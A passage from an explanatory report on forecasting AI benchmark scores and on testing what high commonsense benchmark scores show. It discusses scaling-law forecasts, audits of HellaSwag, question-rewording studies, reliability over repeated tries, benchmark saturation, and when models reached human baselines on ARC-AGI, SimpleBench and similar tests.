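All four models score within 4 points of one another on WinoGrande, but their MMLU scores range from near chance to 64%. No single curve relating MMLU score to computation could fit both OPT and Yi. Fitting a separate curve for each model family avoids this problem, but most families have only three to five models. Ruan and colleagues found that an accurate forecast usually needs at least five models from one family, and even then the forecast could be accurate on one task and fail on another.

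### Forecasting from other benchmarks

Ruan and colleagues avoided this problem by making predictions from a model's scores on easier benchmarks instead of its training computation. They call these relationships observational scaling laws because a forecaster can find them by observing public models, without training any.

They began with 77 base models from 21 families, each with scores on eight common benchmarks. The scores overlap a great deal, since a model that does well on one test usually does well on the others. A standard statistical technique, principal component analysis, therefore let them replace each model's eight scores with three numbers that keep about 97% of the variation. The first is close to a general average and accounts for nearly 80% by itself. The other two mainly separate models that are strong in mathematics and programming from the rest. Finally, they fitted a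 sigmoid that turns the three numbers into a score on the task of interest:

predicted score = *h* × σ(*β*₁*S*₁ + *β*₂*S*₂ + *β*₃*S*₃ + *α*), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*x*))

*S*₁ to *S*₃ are the model's three numbers, the *β*s and *α* are fitted values, and *h* allows for a ceiling or floor and is usually 1. Within a family, the three numbers rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of computation. Families differ in how much capability they get from the same computation, so a single curve does not fit both OPT and Yi.

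Ruan and colleagues tested the formula by fitting it only to the 47 models trained with no more computation than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, then predicting the scores of the other 30. They chose four BIG-bench tasks that others had labelled emergent: subtracting three-digit numbers, multiplying two-digit numbers, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. On all four, performance followed a smooth curve, and the formula's predictions were more accurate than those based on training computation. For the two arithmetic tasks, they had to lower the cut-off to a quarter of its usual level because many models below the usual cut-off could already do the sums.

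Their formula for predicting scores on word unscrambling shows how a smooth curve can look like a jump. It gives the following scores for models trained like Llama 2.

| Training operations | 8.4 × 10²¹ | 8.4 × 10²² | 8.4 × 10²³ | 8.4 × 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted score | 1% | 9% | 43% | 85% |

A developer who had trained only the first two models would have found the task nearly impossible for the first and still hard for the second, so the third model's performance would have been a surprise. The curve is easy to see with results from dozens of models in between.

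Ruan and colleagues also published their formulas in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The forecasts for the four tasks held up well. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to old data, because nobody could have adjusted the formulas to suit the results.

Other results were weaker. The predicted curve for a task about phonetic spelling did not match the real one, possibly because none of the eight benchmarks tests anything similar. The formulas predicted how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent carrying out tasks over many steps, but those tests held out only one or two models. When the researchers held out a fifth of the models, the forecasts were too low. For Persian, where few of the weaker models did better than guessing, the margins of error could be wide.

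The method also needs the new model's scores on the easier benchmarks. It can estimate how a finished model will do on a test nobody has run yet, but predicting the score of a model that doesn't exist means first guessing its scores on the easier benchmarks. Once strong models all get nearly full marks on HellaSwag and WinoGrande, those scores are little help in telling the models apart.

### A common scale for models and benchmarks

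Ho and colleagues' capability scale gets around that last problem by linking easy benchmarks to hard ones through models that have taken both. The formula for WinoGrande in the last section is a special case of theirs:

score = σ(*a* × (*C* − *D*))

*C* is the model's capability, and *D* and *a* are the benchmark's difficulty and steepness. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. A program adjusts all these numbers together until the formula matches 1,324 published scores as closely as possible.

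Ho and colleagues measured the error by cross-validation. They hid a tenth of the scores, fitted the formula to the rest, predicted the hidden scores, and repeated this for each tenth. The mean squared error was 0.0098, which corresponds to a typical miss of about 10 percentage points. Part of the error arises because the formula rates each model with a single number, although models specialise. Claude models, for example, are better at programming and worse at working out where photographs were taken than their other scores imply. A second version of the formula, with straight lines in place of the S-curve, did equally well. The distance between two models on the scale therefore can't be determined from these data, although their order is fairly secure.

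Filling in a hidden score is easier than forecasting, because the other nine-tenths of the scores include those of later models. A real forecast requires extending the trend in *C*. Ho and colleagues tested this with a forecast as of September 2024 and found that it would have slightly underestimated *C* over the following year. Every model that advanced the frontier after that date was a reasoning model, and the earlier trend included none.

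The same error in predicting capability can cause a small error in the predicted score on one benchmark and a large error on another. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models gained 0.35 units of capability a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards, so extending the earlier rate would have given a prediction 0.34 units too low after one year. A model expected to score 50% would then have scored 58% on a benchmark as gradual as WinoGrande (*a* = 1) and 85% on a hypothetical benchmark five times as steep. The size of the acceleration is uncertain, since the method for detecting one wrongly found an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none.

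New benchmarks are the hardest to place on this scale. When every model scores close to zero, the data come from the flat part of the curve, where a slightly difficult benchmark looks the same as an extremely difficult one. Ho and colleagues therefore think their difficulty estimates for the newest tests are probably too high. Anyone who judges a test by models' first few failures on it is likely to overestimate its difficulty too.

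### Why averages are easier to forecast than single tasks

Ruan and colleagues also tried predicting the average BBH score from computation alone. To their surprise, this worked reasonably well, although it had done badly on single tasks. They suggest that averaging over many tasks reduces the noise. If a forecast is off by about 20 points on each of 23 tasks, and the errors are independent, the average will be off by only about 4 points (20/√23).

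Averaging across tasks doesn't cancel errors that push every score in the same direction. A new training method, such as the one behind reasoning models, raises most scores together, which makes the forecast for the average too low. A forecast for the next model built in the same way is therefore more reliable than one for three years ahead. Ho and colleagues' extrapolation puts the best models at about 4.4 units in October 2028, compared with 2.65 for GPT-5 in 2025, and they call it naive because it ignores whatever is driving the trend.

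Pretraining loss is a better guide than computation when models are trained on the same data. *Small-Scale Experiments* reports that such models have about the same capabilities if their loss is the same, even if they differ in size or design. Comparing loss can mislead when the data differ. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text. One collection seemed better for a set of conversational questions when they measured loss on ordinary web pages, and the other seemed better when they measured it on computer code. Training after pretraining also weakens the link between loss and capabilities, as the gap between GPT-4o and o3 showed.

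Some researchers predict scores without fitting a curve. *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (2023) describes machine-learning programs that predict BIG-bench results from records of past experiments, using the model's size and other details of how the test was run. Like Ruan and colleagues' method, these programs rely on similarities to tasks and models already on record.

A forecaster can therefore make a fairly good prediction of the next model's average over many tasks, and of its score on a benchmark where earlier models are already well above chance. For a single benchmark of that kind, it is reasonable to expect an error of around 10 points. When every model so far has scored near chance on a task, scores could start rising with the next model or stay flat for years, and a forecaster can't tell which from past scores alone. The failures that critics publish are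 mostly on such tasks, because a question makes a good example only while models keep getting it wrong.

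## Experiments on what a high commonsense score shows

A forecaster can correctly predict that the next model will score 95% on HellaSwag without knowing what the score will mean. The model might have common sense, or it might reject badly written endings, rely on tricks that work on only one benchmark, remember familiar wording, or have been lucky. Researchers test these explanations by changing one thing about the test and seeing how the score changes.

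### Removing the question

In *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Li and colleagues had already found that Gopher could score 57% on HellaSwag from the endings alone, compared with 25% for guessing. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2026) looked for the reason by having Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, check all 10,042 questions in HellaSwag's public validation set for faults.

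| Fault | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Bad grammar or typos in the passage | 30.9% |
| Bad grammar or typos in the right ending | 24.1% |
| Bad grammar or typos in at least one wrong ending | 68.6% |
| At least one wrong ending that is nonsense in itself | 85.1% |
| More than one right ending | 8.0% |
| A better ending than the official one | 1.1% |

One wrong ending recommends "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats", and a reader can reject it without knowing what the passage was about. Such endings are common because an early language model wrote the wrong endings, while the right ones came from existing text.

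The 85.1% figure is uncertain because the two people who checked a sample of 100 questions agreed with each other about this fault only 40% of the time. The grammar counts are more reliable, since Gemini and the two people agreed with one another on 69% to 86% of the sample.

Chizhov and colleagues then deleted the passages and tested ten models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. On average, 68% of a model's answers stayed the same. Contamination explains this poorly, because the models also repeated many of their wrong answers, which they could not have memorised from an answer key.

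Chizhov and colleagues conclude from the 68% that the passage plays no decisive role in about that share of cases. This overstates the result, because a model can reach the same answer twice for different reasons. When choosing from a written list, Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters scored 92% with the passage and 70% without it. Two unrelated sets of answers with those scores would match on about 65% of questions, and Qwen's matched on 70%, so its score without the passage is more informative than its match rate. For Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, the expected match was 36% and the actual match was 69%, so the small model was judging the endings largely without using the passage.

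As in the tests on Gopher, WinoGrande is much harder to answer from the options alone, because they are only a word or two long. Without the sentence, Google's Gemma 3 fell from 58.9% to 49.8%, which is chance level. On PIQA, the same model fell only from 86.4% to 77.1% without the question.

If a program's score falls to chance without the question, the answer options alone do not give the answer away. This result does not rule out cues in the question, because a program that relied on word associations there would also fall to chance, just as a program with common sense would. Paul Trichelair and colleagues looked for such cues in 2019 and identified the 37 Winograd sentences that a program can solve by simple word association.

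Yanai Elazar and colleagues later scored Winograd sentences more strictly, giving credit only when a model got both sentences of a pair right. Under this scoring, guessing earns 25% instead of 50%, and a rule that ignores the changed word earns nothing. Language models with no special training on the task did no better than guessing. But a system that gets 90% of the sentences right must still get at least 80% of the pairs right, because each wrong sentence affects only one pair. A rule that ignored the changed word therefore can't explain the 90.1% that a system reached in 2019, although subtler cues may have helped.

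People taking multiple-choice exams also use cues, and often cross out a silly option before thinking about the rest. A person who saw only HellaSwag's endings would probably score well above 25%. Rejecting the vinyl seats also takes a little knowledge of the world, so a model that scores well without the passage may still have common sense. But its score shows that it can do well without relating the ending to the passage, which is the skill HellaSwag was designed to measure.

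### Comparing scores with other tasks

If a benchmark measures common sense, models that do well on it should also do well on other tasks that need common sense. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested this with 23 open models from six families, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. They ranked the models on HellaSwag, WinoGrande, Social IQa and PIQA, and then on eight smaller sets of questions. Three sets concern feelings, sarcasm and false beliefs, three concern what a speaker implies or takes for granted, and two concern the timing and physical possibility of events.

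They compared the rankings with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. They repeated the comparison with a revised version of each benchmark, in which other researchers had removed faulty questions or paraphrased the text.

| Benchmark | Average correlation with the eight tasks | Same, for the revised version | Average shift in a model's rank |
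|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 0.379 | 0.373 | 5.7 places |
| WinoGrande | 0.343 | 0.250 | 5.7 places |
| HellaSwag | 0.340 | 0.335 | 5.9 places |
| Social IQa | 0.279 | 0.282 | 6.3 places |

These relationships are weak. Shuffling 23 models at random would move each by 7.7 places on average, so picking a model for one of the eight tasks by its HellaSwag rank would work only somewhat better than picking at random. Cleaning up the benchmarks didn't help. The filtered version of HellaSwag ranks the models in much the same order as the original, which suggests that the faults the audit found distort a model's score more than its rank.

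The averages hide large differences between tasks. WinoGrande scores had a correlation of 0.883 with scores on the questions about a character's false beliefs. All four benchmarks also predicted performance on TRIP, which tests the ability to judge whether a series of everyday physical events is possible. Correlations with most of the other tasks were weak or inconsistent, and some were negative.

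Even a strong correlation may arise only because better models tend to do better at everything. Gevers and Daelemans therefore adjusted for model size, model family, and scores on tests of grammar, mathematics and science. After these adjustments, none of the correlations was statistically significant. But with only 23 models and so many adjustments, the study could easily have missed a real relationship, and some of the estimates remained large.

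A second analysis was more favorable to the benchmarks. Gevers and Daelemans fitted a formula to five model families and used it to predict the scores of the sixth, repeating this for each family. They measured accuracy with *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than the average score, and negative for worse ones. Adding the commonsense scores to size and the other tests raised *R*² from −0.28 to 0.48 for false beliefs and from 0.04 to 0.45 for TRIP. *R*² stayed below zero for sarcasm and for CEI, a test of social inference.

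The results for false beliefs and TRIP are evidence against high scores coming entirely from tricks specific to the benchmarks, since scores earned that way would not predict performance on other tests. They are much weaker evidence that the benchmarks measure the skills they are named for. If they did, Social IQa should predict social tasks best, and PIQA physical ones. Overall, though, benchmarks that matched a task's subject correlated less with it than benchmarks that did not.

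Some of the weak results are probably noise. CEI had only 31 questions, so a model's score could easily be off by 9 points by chance, which is enough to change how the models rank. The study scored every model by log-probability, and its models include Pythia and OPT, which date from 2023 or earlier. Its results are therefore little evidence about reasoning models that write out their answers.

Human test scores have the same weakness. *Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025) points out that people who practise part of an IQ test get better at that part, but their scores become less predictive of how they will do on other tasks. Psychologists therefore limit how often someone takes the same test. Fodor argues that the problem is probably worse for language models, because developers can adapt a model's design and training data to a benchmark far more thoroughly than a tutor can coach a student.

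### Rewording the question

A model that has learned how to solve a problem should still solve it when the names or numbers change. *GSM-Symbolic* (Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2024) made such changes to school arithmetic problems and sometimes added an irrelevant remark. The models of the time lost accuracy, most of all on problems with the added remark. *Alice in Wonderland* (Marianna Nezhurina and colleagues, 2024) told models how many brothers and sisters Alice has and asked how many sisters her brother has. Models often failed to count Alice herself.

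Fodor collects similar results from that period. GPT-4 got nearly everything right on some versions of a false-belief task but nothing right on two slightly different ones. When researchers paraphrased questions, ChatGPT changed its answers to between 20% and 40% of them. Fodor takes this as evidence that language models learn superficial rules instead of the structure of a problem. That was a reasonable reading of those models, but developers have since replaced all of them.

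A newer example, which spread online in early 2026, is the question of whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash the car. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but the short distance suggests walking. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich describes putting the question to each model once and then ten more times. According to *"Car Wash" test with 53 models*, the tester's own post about the results, 11 models answered that one should drive on the single run, but only five of those did so consistently over the ten later runs. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were wrong every time.

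The same post reports that 71.5% of about 10,000 people chose to drive. If so, more than a quarter made the mistake that supposedly shows a machine's lack of understanding. Some probably answered without much thought, but the same could be said of a model that has to answer at once. As with Alexander's five-year-old, one wrong answer doesn't prove that common sense is missing. But ten wrong answers in a row look more like a fixed habit than inattention, so human slips don't excuse them.

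Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, ran the question 20 times on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with each of several prompts. With the bare question, the model was never right. Adding details about the user's car and where it was parked raised the score to 30%. Instructions to set out the situation, the task, the action and the result raised it to 85%, presumably because the model then had to state the goal of a clean car before answering. The model evidently had the knowledge that washing a car requires the car, but didn't use it without additional prompting.

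*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a follow-up study, found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 100 times out of 100 with those instructions alone, but between 0% and 30% of the time when the experimenter placed them inside a longer prompt of the kind that commercial products use.

In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) turned the idea into a benchmark of 1,145 questions. Each asks for a plan or a calculation that rests on something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. Of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7 did best, avoiding the trap in 54.8% of questions, and eight models scored below 30%. When asked directly about the underlying fact, without the task, models could often state what they had failed to use. That fits Jo's result, although asking directly also gives the model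 a cue about which fact matters.

These scores don't show how often models make such mistakes in everyday use. Wu and colleagues rewrote the questions until a strong model failed them, and kept the ones it failed. They also gave no credit when a model noticed the impossibility but supplied a plan anyway, although such an answer is unhelpful rather than ignorant. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, did this on 44% of questions.

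Later models have done better on the original question. In Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, a poll that Wunderlich's company ran on 35 models, 12 chose to drive and 22 to walk. Claude Opus 4.8 chose to drive in Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll*, but only in a single run. The question had been circulating online, so a right answer to the exact wording is no longer good evidence of common sense. A right answer to a new variation still rules out the possibility that the model simply remembered the wording. If the variation's most prominent detail points to the wrong answer, a right answer also rules out a habit of following that detail.

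### Repeating the question

A model that is right 97% of the time can still be unreliable over repeated tries. If its errors were independent, it would get four tries in a row right only 0.97⁴ ≈ 89% of the time, and 16 in a row only 61% of the time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much reliability falls over repeated tries in practice.

Their benchmark, from Google DeepMind, has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Each family has a seed question and three variants with different names, order or images. In one family, the model has to count the coffee mugs in a picture without steam rising from them. Kelly and colleagues ran each prompt six times on each of 18 models and calculated the chance that four of the six runs, picked at random, would all be right. If five of the six runs were right, for example, the chance is one in three.

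| What has to be right | Average of the top five models | If every try had an independent 97% chance |
|---|---|---|
| One try at one prompt | 96.9% | 97% |
| Four tries at one prompt | 95.5% | 89% |
| Four tries at all four prompts in a family | 85.8% | 61% |

The top models are far more consistent than they would be if their errors were independent, because they fail the same prompts repeatedly. The clearest case is GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 97.8% on one try and 97.5% when all four tries had to be right. It failed about 11 of the 544 prompts every time. Retrying wouldn't help a user who asked one of those questions, but a user who asked any of the others could almost always rely on the answer.

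Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail these tasks for lack of capability, because they can solve nearly every family at least once. But a model counts as solving a family if it gets just one of 16 tries right across four different prompts. GPT-6.2 Astra meets this standard for every family, even those with a prompt it never solved. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in the strictest score came from prompts a model always failed, and the other half from prompts it sometimes got right.

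A high score under these conditions rules out luck, and the variants make memorised wording an unlikely explanation too. The exam also comes close to repeating the *GSM-Symbolic* experiment on current models. It has 40 families on arithmetic, following rules and rearranging text, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3% on them even when all 16 tries had to be right. On this kind of task, changing the surface details no longer lowers the best models' scores much.

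The exam provides less evidence about common sense, because only four of its families, with 16 prompts between them, test commonsense and physical reasoning. These four belong to a group of 18 families on reasoning and language, where the best models scored 88.9% on the strictest measure, equivalent to 16 families out of 18. With so few families, the margin of error runs from 72% to 100%. Misread images account for 73% of wrong answers, mainly because a model misjudged a position or miscounted objects. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text.

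The choice of prompts also affects the scores. Kelly and colleagues kept a seed only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and they selected the variants in a similar way. The exam therefore overstates how often models fail ordinary easy questions. The leading models all came out after the selection, so nobody had picked the prompts for being hard for them. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, wasn't on the selection panel either. Its strictest score was 54.2%, compared with 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which is a large gain in reliability between two generations of the company's models.

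Some of the remaining failures may be due to flawed questions. Four people tried each seed question, but nobody outside the team solved the variants. In one family of spatial reasoning prompts, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while almost none failed the other three prompts. The variant passed manual review and may well reveal a real blind spot in the models, but an independent human baseline would settle whether it does.

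People were less accurate than the best models on a single try. They scored 90.8% on the seeds in the final exam, even though Kelly and colleagues had dropped every seed that more than one of the four people got wrong. If errors were independent, people with that accuracy would get 16 tries in a row right only about 21% of the time. Nobody has tested people on 16 tries in a row, so we don't know whether the models' 85.8% is better or worse than human reliability.

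Fodor responds to such comparisons by arguing that people and models fail for different reasons. People lose concentration or run out of working memory, whereas models apply a superficial rule to a problem they haven't understood. The exam partly supports this. People did worst on arithmetic and reasoning and best on images, while the models did the reverse. In 8% of wrong answers, a model missed a changed detail and either solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise, much as Fodor would predict. But small models sometimes worked out the right result and then wrote down a different one, which looks very much like a slip. And on one seed about an event that never happened, three of the four people also accepted the false premise and named a real treaty.

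## How long benchmarks last

Past benchmarks give some idea of how long a test that models now fail will stay difficult, but the answer depends on which benchmarks we count and when we consider one finished. Two surveys made these choices differently and got very different results.

### When the best models can't be told apart

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studies 60 text benchmarks, including HellaSwag, WinoGrande, Social IQa and PIQA. The paper defines a benchmark as saturated when the gaps between its top models could easily be due to chance and their scores are close to the highest the test allows. Its saturation index measures the first condition on a scale from 0 to 1.

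MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, shows how the index works. OpenAI's o3 had the best score, 99.2%, and the fifth-best model scored 98.2%. The calculation first estimates how large a gap chance could produce between two such scores, *s*₁ and *s*₅, on a test with *n* questions:

SE = √[(*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) / √*n*] = √[(0.0079 + 0.0177) / 22.4] = 0.034

Dividing the actual gap by this figure gives *R* = 0.010 / 0.034 ≈ 0.30, so the index is *e*^(−*R*²) ≈ 0.92. The index is 1 if the top five models tie exactly, 0.37 if the gap equals the chance figure, and 0.02 if the gap is twice the chance figure.

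Twenty-nine of the 60 benchmarks scored at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high saturation, and 14 of those scored at least 0.9. These counts depend heavily on one choice in the formula. The usual standard error divides by *n*, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by √*n* so that a few enormous benchmarks aren't all classed as unsaturated. With the usual formula, MATH-500 would score 0.14, which they class as low. When they applied that formula to all 60 benchmarks, only 18% stayed in the same class, out of five, but the ranking changed little. The index is therefore better for ranking benchmarks than for counting how many are saturated.

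It also leaves out the second half of the definition. LiveBench, which its makers update regularly to avoid contamination, has an index of 0.99 although its best models score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation because a new kind of model could still outscore the current ones. The 29 nevertheless include such benchmarks.

A benchmark's age made surprisingly little difference to whether it was highly saturated. Of the benchmarks released in the previous two years, 42.9% were highly saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant. If 43% of benchmarks saturated within two years and the rest kept saturating at the same rate, about 75% would be saturated after five. The actual figure may be lower because the saturation index can fall again when one model scores well above the others. Akhtar and colleagues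 also needed reasonably current leaderboards, which may have excluded some older saturated benchmarks, since researchers tend to stop updating a leaderboard once the top scores are close together.

Benchmarks with private test sets were about as saturated as public ones, but only four were private, too few to show that keeping the questions hidden doesn't help. There was also no meaningful difference between the 28 benchmarks with multiple-choice or similar formats and the 31 that require free answers, which is a more balanced comparison. Larger tests had lower saturation indexes, but this is partly a result of the formula, in which the same gap counts for more when *n* is larger.

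Benchmarks written by experts held up better than others of similar age. Akhtar and colleagues give the ARC-AGI puzzles as an example of one that had lasted, but the original set no longer holds up. Ten of the models in ARC Prize's *Results* for June to November 2026 have the same score on it, 98.5%, so its index is now 1.

### When a model passes 80%

Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, used a simpler rule. They listed 52 reasoning benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had used to present their models, and counted a benchmark as solved once any of those models had scored at least 80%. Of the 52, 27 were solved and 25 were not. The pattern below combines their list of release years with their figures for the unsolved benchmarks.

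| Released | Benchmarks | Passed 80% by about August 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 or earlier | 18 | 16 | 89% |
| 2024 | 16 | 8 | 50% |
| 2025 | 18 | 3 | 17% |

The two older benchmarks that no model had solved, ActivityNet and EgoSchema, both require understanding video. Deveci and Ataman date both to before 2023, but their own list puts EgoSchema in 2023. They also write that models had solved nearly all the benchmarks released before 2025. That is true of those from 2023 and earlier, but half of the 2024 benchmarks were still unsolved.

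Age matters far more here than in the other survey, mainly because a benchmark that passes a fixed threshold stays solved, so the share solved in any group can only rise with time. The saturation index depends instead on how the current leaders compare with one another.

The two rules can also disagree about a single test. LiveBench, at 79%, would count as saturated under the index but unsolved under the threshold. If the top five models on a 2,500-question test scored between 82% and 95%, the test would count as solved under the threshold, but its index would be about 0.01 because the test still separates the models very well.

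Neither rule is based on human performance. A model that scores 80% on HellaSwag is still more than 15 points below the human baseline, while on other tests 80% may be better than most people can do. The date when a model first did as well as people on the same questions is more relevant to the dispute about common sense. We can look for that date in a few tests built specifically to show a gap between people and machines.

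### Three generations of ARC-AGI

The AI researcher François Chollet published the first ARC-AGI test in November 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules vary from puzzle to puzzle, so memorised facts are of little use. Two people who tried the private test puzzles scored 97% and 98%, and between them solved every puzzle, according to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

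Chollet wrote in December 2024 that GPT-3 had scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o only 5% in 2024. The reasoning models that followed did far better, and by June 2026 Claude Fable 5 had scored 98.5%, slightly more than either person.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with harder puzzles of the same kind. In May, Chollet and colleagues reported that o3 had scored 3%. A system that the company Poetiq built around existing models reached 54% in December, according to IntuitionLabs, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 83.3% in March 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026.

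How that compares with people depends on what the official human score of 100% means. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, gave each puzzle to between two and ten members of the public and kept the puzzles that at least two of them solved, so the score doesn't require any one person to have solved every puzzle. The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* argues from ARC Prize's own technical paper that a comparable figure for people would be about 53%.

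Both figures can be right. If each of five people has a 53% chance of solving a puzzle, at least two of them will solve it about 85% of the time. If the other puzzles are discarded, the test is 100% solvable by people, but a typical person still gets little more than half of it right. AI passed ARC-AGI-2 in December 2025 by the standard of a typical person, but no model on ARC Prize's leaderboard has passed it yet by the official standard. The 53% figure is the better comparison for a single model's score because the 100% figure combines the successes of many people.

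The third test, from March 2026, replaced the grids with 135 small turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize tried the games on about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for puzzle skill. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by those who finished it, so a model has to be efficient as well as successful.

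ARC Prize put frontier AI's score on ARC-AGI-3 at 0.26% at launch, according to *Announcing ARC-AGI-3*, Elektrine's repost of its announcement. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% soon afterwards. In July, GPT-5.6 scored 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. On 2 September, less than six months after the test came out, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%.

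The same model also scored 62.7% when the test was run differently. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two setups. In the standard setup, which is the same for every developer's models, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. In the adapted setup, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and can compress long sessions, as OpenAI designed it to do. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapted setup but still only 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). In another post that month, Mowshowitz gave Claude Fable 5.2's score on the standard setup as 79%.

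ARC Prize defends the standard setup as the fairest way to compare developers, and thinks a future AI with general intelligence should be able to pass under those conditions. The adapted setup seems fairer for comparing models with people. People playing these games remember what they were thinking a few moves earlier, and having to rely on written notes would presumably lower their scores too.

With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has worked out a game's rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after models could finish the games.

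### SimpleBench and Humanity's Sixth Sense

SimpleBench is closer to the questions that Marcus and Davis published. It has 213 six-option multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, many of them trick questions. Its creator, Philip, who runs the YouTube channel AI Explained, announced it in September 2024. He wrote in *Simple Bench* that English speakers could score over 90% while leading models got less than 50%. The best of the first 13 models tested, o1-preview, scored 41.7%.

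The nine people tested averaged 83.7%, lower than Philip had suggested. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026) reports that each answered 25 randomly chosen questions, for a total of 225 answers. Even if all the answers were independent, the margin of error would be about 5 points either way.

Models climbed steadily towards that baseline. Gemini 3 Pro led the SimpleBench leaderboard in November 2025 with 76.4%, and Claude Fable 5 later scored 81.9%. In a copy of the leaderboard that Tabbit made on 8 September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro 86.5%. Tabbit could not recheck those two figures, but the SimpleBench website supports the conclusion that models had passed the baseline. By November, its team had struck out "Still Surpasses" in the slogan about human reasoning, along with the sentence saying that people outperformed every tested model.

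The date when models passed the human baseline is not clear-cut. Fable 5 was within the margin of error of the baseline before Fable 5.1 exceeded it, and Fable 5.1 would still fall short of the 90% that Philip first gave as the human score. The questions were private at launch, but the test did not stay difficult for much more than two years.

Models are still far behind people on Humanity's Sixth Sense, which the AI company Elorian released with Scale AI on 8 October 2026. It has 522 questions about things that a photograph or video implies but doesn't show directly. One shows a striped flag, and the model has to work out that the wind is blowing towards the camera. Another shows a shelf full of law journals, and the model has to say whether two more white books would fit. Models write their own answers, and an answer counts only if it meets every point on a human-written marking scheme.

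According to Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), people scored 93.1% and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%. The gap was widest on questions about what people in a scene intend or attend to, where the scores were 89.1% and 46.1%. Some of the marking looks strict. For example, three leading models got no credit for saying that a traveller in a landscape painting entered from the lower-left side, because the correct answer was the bottom edge.

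Elorian also tested older models. OpenAI's Sol models scored 30.0% in version 5.6, 31.2% in version 6 and 46.6% in version 6.1, which appeared less than a month after version 6. The small gain between the first two scores gave no reason to expect the large one that followed.

| Test | Launched | First score | Human baseline | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 97% and 98%, from two people | By June 2026 |
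| ARC-AGI-2, typical person | March 2025 | 3% (o3) | About 53% | December 2025 |
| ARC-AGI-2, official panel | March 2025 | 3% (o3) | 100% | Not yet (95.8%) |
| ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup | March 2026 | 0.26% | Median actions on each level | September 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | March 2026 | 0.26% | Median actions on each level | Not yet (79%) |
| SimpleBench | September 2024 | 41.7% (o1-preview) | 83.7%, from nine people | September 2026 |
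| Humanity's Sixth Sense | October 2026 | 53.6% (GPT-6 Astra) | 93.1% | Not at launch |

### Estimating a lifetime when some tests are unsolved

Averaging the times in the last column would underestimate the typical lifetime, because it leaves out the tests that models have not yet passed, including those that will last longest. Counting the unsolved tests as if they had ended today would also underestimate it, because their real lifetimes are longer than their current ages.

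Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, and they handle it with survival analysis. For each age at which a model passed a test, the calculation includes only the *n* tests that people were still following and that no model had passed before that age. If models passed *d* of those *n* tests at that age, the share of tests still unsolved is multiplied by (1 − *d*/*n*). An unsolved test counts in *n* up to its present age and then drops out, so nobody has to guess when a model will pass it.

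Suppose we use the official panel score for ARC-AGI-2, which makes it unsolved after 20 months, and the adapted setup for ARC-AGI-3. If we exclude Humanity's Sixth Sense because its scores date from its launch, four tests remain.

| Months after launch | Tests still in the count | Test that falls | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | ARC-AGI-3 | 3/4 = 75% |
| 24 | 2 | SimpleBench | 75% × 1/2 = 37.5% |
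| 79 | 1 | ARC-AGI-1 | 0% |

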